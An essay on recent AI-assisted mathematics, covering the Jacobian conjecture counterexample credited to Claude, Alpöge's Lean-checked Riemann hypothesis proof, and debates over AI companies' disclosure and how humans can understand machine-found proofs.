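The Jacobian conjecture was that a polynomial map which is reversible near every point is also reversible as a whole. On July 20, Alpöge announced that this is false in three dimensions, in a casual post on X quoted in the title of Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*. According to Ramos and colleagues, the announcement credited Claude Fable, and also credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question. Those credits don't include how Fable searched.

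Checking the map takes minutes. It sends the points (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same place, (−1/4, 0, 0), so it can't be reversed. A short calculation shows that its Jacobian determinant, which tests whether a map can be reversed near a point, equals −2 everywhere. But the calculation makes the example look like an enormous coincidence, because about 1,300 coefficients have to cancel and the map has only 360 to adjust.

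A day later, Tao made it look much less like one in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on his blog, What's new. He starts with the fact that multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. He fixes the scale of the two polynomials and makes sure that they share no root. A typical cubic has three linear factors, and any of them could have been the linear polynomial we started with, so we can't tell from the cubic alone which of three pairs produced it. But if we change a pair only slightly, the root of the linear polynomial stays near its old position, away from the roots of the quadratic, so we can still tell which factor was which. Multiplication is therefore reversible locally but not globally, as a counterexample requires.

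The pair has five coefficients in total, but the counterexample needs three dimensions, so Tao imposes two equations on the coefficients. This leaves a curved three-dimensional space. For one choice of the second equation, this space is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and the map on it is Fable's map after a trivial change of variables. Tao verifies this with some algebra, but writes that he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

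Other people had already found the geometric idea, and Tao rewrote it with as little algebraic geometry as he could. He disclosed that he had used an AI chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. Mathematicians recovered most of the technique in about a day, apparently from the formula alone. They didn't find out whether Fable had started from multiplying polynomials or reached the formula by a quite different route, which someone looking for the next counterexample would want to know.

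People also want different kinds of explanation. In *Jacobian Conjecture*, Zepeda-Rodriguez, Kreinovich and Nguyen show that some simple properties account for which combinations of variables appear in the map, but they leave its coefficients as an open problem. Tao's construction produces the coefficients by direct calculation, but a reader may still feel that the calculation doesn't explain them.

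### The unit distance companion paper

The outside mathematicians who wrote the companion paper on unit distance had both the proof and OpenAI's shortened chain of thought, but they could have explained most of the mathematics, including Sawin's point about number fields, from the proof alone.

They learned from the chain of thought that the search had mostly been for a counterexample. This is useful to know because other conjectures may also have survived partly because few people tried to disprove them. But a mathematician who only wanted to use number fields on another problem in geometry could have skipped the chain of thought.

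Both proofs were short enough for specialists to read, and people who already knew the relevant mathematics were interested enough to explain them. The Riemann hypothesis proof is a much harder test.

### How Alpöge and Claude reached the Riemann hypothesis

The main idea comes from Stepanov's proof of an easier version of the hypothesis, for function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. Stepanov's argument counts points using an auxiliary function that vanishes many times at each of them. A function of limited degree has a limited number of zeros, so if each point accounts for 100 of them, there can't be very many points. Mathematicians detect this repeated vanishing, called multiplicity, by differentiating, but nobody has a good way to differentiate a whole number.

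Alpöge published a timeline of his work with Claude. It starts on October 6 with a determinant argument that OpenAI released that day, and ends on November 16 (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*). Alpöge says he immediately recognized OpenAI's argument as Stepanov's method without the multiplicity, and then looked for a way to put the multiplicity back. By his account, he and Claude combined two quite different ideas from a simplified setting at his direction, and he guided the work to the corresponding situation for the real problem.

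After that, he writes, "Claude began to leave me in awe." Claude suggested a long chain of theta lifts, which are operations that turn one highly symmetric function into another. Each link serves as one unit of multiplicity, and the chain has about √X links for a sum over the prime powers up to X.

Alpöge admits that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics Claude used. Claude compiled the timeline, and parts of it paraphrase a summary that he warns might make no sense. He had drafted a longer account of how the pieces came together, including the confusion and false starts, but a trusted mathematician advised him to get to the point. That was probably good advice for an announcement, but it's a pity, because the longer account sounds like just what people who ask about method want to read.

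OpenAI's October release is the best evidence so far that a proof can be enough without a record of how it was found. A mathematician recognized the significance of one of its arguments and, in less than six weeks, turned it into a proof of the most famous open problem in mathematics. He doesn't mention needing to know how OpenAI's model had found the argument. But he had been preparing for this problem since he was a student and had one of the strongest models in the world to help him, so a doctoral student with the same PDF would probably have got much less out of it.

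### What people understand of the proof so far

Alpöge released the proof only as Lean code. He said he had not posted the written version partly because it was more than 250,000 pages long, and that it would be inappropriate to publish such "slop". Three days later he admitted the length was a joke. Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, puts the real figure at 60,000 pages and quotes Alpöge's guess that "most is unnecessary in the end".

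People quickly became certain of the theorem, but understanding it will take far longer. Sutherland had compiled all 175,187 files by 16:43 UTC on the day of the release. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) collects the first reactions. Filippo Nuccio, a number theorist, said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expected the proof to stand but thought it would take years to distil the ideas. Tao ranked three results announced that day by how well people had "digested" them and put this one last, behind the new results on the Euler and Navier–Stokes equations.

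Readers already have an outline of the proof in *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide by outsiders that divides the argument into 14 components around one hard estimate. The estimate concerns the difference between a weighted sum over the primes and its expected value. If the Riemann hypothesis is true, this difference grows no faster than about √x. Alpöge and Claude prove that a combination of such differences stays below x^(1/2 + 9ε), where ε can be as small as we like, throughout certain ranges, each running from some number Y to Y^(3/2). A zero to the right of the centre line would push the difference above that limit somewhere in those ranges, so there isn't one. The zeros come in mirror pairs, so there can't be one on the left either.

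Number theorists know how to derive the hypothesis from the estimate. The hard part is proving the estimate, which requires the chains of theta lifts and a great deal of other modern theory. An expert can therefore identify where the new ideas are but not explain why they work.

On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran this version through six checkers, and all accepted it. The new proof is more than 220 times shorter than the original, so Alpöge was right that most of the original was unnecessary. But shorter code isn't always clearer, and the "readable edition" that Sernau also posted is about 300,000 lines long.

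On the day Alpöge announced his proof, Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft of another attempt at a proof, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Brian Conrad had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours later, Torres reports, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it with the help of AI models. For now, the only proof mathematicians can trust is one they can't read. Most would surely prefer to start from the correct proof, but if Masullo's approach fails, they will at least be able to see where it failed and what he was trying to do.

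### Whether the complaint applies to Anthropic

Most of the mathematicians' anger since September has been directed at OpenAI, but some of it would apply equally to Anthropic. Tao notes that Alpöge used an internal model, the practice AGMAI asked companies to stop. Alpöge named the model only as Claude, and his four-page announcement gives a timeline but not the prompts, chains of thought or cost. OpenAI at least published the number of tokens its agents used on Navier–Stokes.

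Anthropic did worse than OpenAI at explaining its proof in prose. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes manuscript was hard to read, but Lei and Ren had its 166 pages to work from when they rewrote it. Alpöge chose not to post even the imperfect, model-written paper that AGMAI asks for. His reason is respectable, since few people would want 60,000 pages, but more would have welcomed a 20-page sketch with gaps. AGMAI also asks companies to supply a short file that states the theorem separately, and even that came from volunteers, as the Lean and Mathlib communities explain.

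Anthropic disclosed more than OpenAI about how people helped its model. Readers know who steered Claude, roughly where he stopped steering, and which earlier argument he started from. On human help with its Navier–Stokes proof, OpenAI has said only that its researchers passed ideas between groups of agents. Alpöge has also promised to study Claude's proof, speak about it and write it up properly, so he accepts the duty Huiberts describes. Tao thinks it will help that "we have a human author to communicate with". He made a similar remark in September, when he called Buckmaster's phone explanation of the forced Euler proof "a refreshing change from AI-based communication modalities".

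Much of this may be Alpöge's doing rather than Anthropic's policy. When Claude found new elliptic curves in October, outsiders had to work out the methods themselves.

Anthropic's record of disclosing failures is mixed. In August it published a smaller result about the zeta function and explained that Claude had produced it unintentionally after being asked to resolve the Riemann hypothesis, which it could not do. Two Anthropic mathematicians, Alpöge and Ralph Furman, had studied Claude's work to see how it related to earlier papers. Because the account showed when Claude had failed on a famous problem, readers could see about three months later how quickly that failure had gone out of date. But Anthropic mentioned the failure because it had a success to report. If Claude had found nothing, outsiders would probably never have heard about the attempt, and they still don't know which other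 famous problems Anthropic has tried.

For its formalization of Fermat's Last Theorem, Anthropic named the researcher who set up the project and reported that Claude worked largely autonomously for 11 days, wrote 13 million lines of Lean and proved 29,500 intermediate theorems. It could publish similar figures for the Riemann hypothesis with almost no effort. The complaint applies to Anthropic about as much as to OpenAI when it concerns internal models and unreported failures, but less when it concerns who did what, at least in this case.

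### "Toxic waste" and Big Math

A week after the Riemann announcement, Tao appeared on Hard Fork, a New York Times podcast. He said the companies are "sitting on this pile of toxic waste that they need to deal with" and do "some minimal cleanup". Faisal (2026), in *Terence Tao Calls Big Tech's AI Math Proofs 'Toxic Waste'*, explains that Tao meant that the proofs were an unwanted by-product of training. Tao said that the companies needed academics to choose problems and check answers until last year, but that their models no longer need this help, so the companies work "completely internally" and usually don't attempt peer review. He thought the companies followed the advice of groups like AGMAI "a little bit", and blamed the race between the companies.

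The phrase suits OpenAI's October release fairly well, since volunteers have had to do some of the cleanup. It suits the Riemann proof less well, because Alpöge had cared about the problem since childhood, and a version 220 times shorter followed within five days. Waste also implies something nobody wants, but Alpöge began with an argument from the October release.

Tao also described what he called strange coincidences: researchers upload their work to a chatbot for help, and a month later a company announces that it has solved the same problem. He stressed that nobody has proved a connection. Companies could do a lot to settle such suspicions by saying what data they used, but he complained that they rarely do.

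In the longer term, he worries about applications. If very advanced mathematics ends up running something like air traffic control and no human understands its methods, he said, people will have traded understanding for output. A Lean proof could guarantee that a scheduling rule never lets two planes come too close in a mathematical model of the airspace. But someone would still have to judge whether the model matches real planes, which is difficult without knowing which assumptions the proof relies on.

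Tao's alternative is "Big Math", named after the Big Science collaborations in physics. Large teams of people and AI systems would systematically map thousands of problems, whereas mathematicians now tend to work on them one at a time. He thinks postdocs and doctoral students could lead such projects because AI lets people enter a complicated subject so quickly.

This would address the secrecy differently from AGMAI's list. Outside mathematicians running the project would see the prompts and failures as they happen, so nobody would have to ask a company to publish them afterwards. A team that tried 5,000 problems would also produce a map of what AI can and can't do, which is what Tao wanted in September. A team using a public model would need no company's permission, but its map would cover only that model. To learn what the strongest models can do, it would need access that companies have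 so far given mainly to their own staff.

### Whether AI can write the explanations

If a model could explain its proofs as well as it finds them, the complaint would be much weaker. But according to Faisal, Tao said on Hard Fork that today's models produce answers without understanding and cannot explain the proofs they generate. Cohn had made the same point more cautiously in September.

The Riemann proof is already a test case. On November 21, the day after its release, Rubinstein, of the University of Waterloo, posted a 164-page guide to the proof he had written with Claude, Codex and Gemini. By the next day the guide had grown to 265 pages. It aims for the style of classical number theory and works out one simple case in full. It deduces the Riemann hypothesis from a main inequality and two smaller estimates. It then reduces the main inequality to thirteen hypotheses in classical language,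 but proves none of them outright.

It is impressive that, in two days, an expert with three AI systems could describe the outer parts of an argument nobody had read and state in ordinary terms what the rest has to show. The hard part is still in the Lean code. Rubinstein calls the guide a work in progress, so the gap is not evidence of a limit on what AI can do. If the thirteen hypotheses have readable proofs by the spring, Aaronson's estimate of years will look too pessimistic.

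A written explanation can also be wrong when the proof is right. Torres summarizes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who argue that when an AI translates a written proof into Lean, a successful check may give no information about the written version. They show that the Lean proof OpenAI released for Navier–Stokes does not correspond to its manuscript. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but it doesn't verify the argument people read in the manuscript. An AI translating from Lean into prose could make the same kind of mistake, and a fluent account of the wrong argument might mislead readers for a long time.

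The illustrated atlas of the proof offers a partial remedy. It links every step of its account to the Lean source. It also splits the proof at the hard estimate, and Lean has separately checked that the estimate implies the Riemann hypothesis, so a reader can trust that the outline fits together before understanding the estimate. If the proof were split at enough points, into pieces short enough to read, Lean could certify most of the structure of an explanation, but not whether the explanation is a good one.

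People would still have to work through the mathematics themselves, and they would need a reason to do so. In *If math is more than proof*, Sanderson (2026) wants academics to define "motivated explanation" and to credit new and compelling ones as they have credited proofs of open problems. If AI becomes good at writing these explanations too, credit for them may run into the same trouble as credit for proofs. That hasn't happened yet, and for now the proposal would reward the people reading 76,000 lines of Lean.

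An AI explanation of a finished proof would also look much like Tao's account of the Jacobian counterexample. It would show why the result holds and how someone might have thought of it. That would answer most of the objections from Cohn and the Fields medallists. It would do much less to answer Tao's complaint, because even the best explanation of a proof would not reveal what hints the model received or which other problems it failed to solve.
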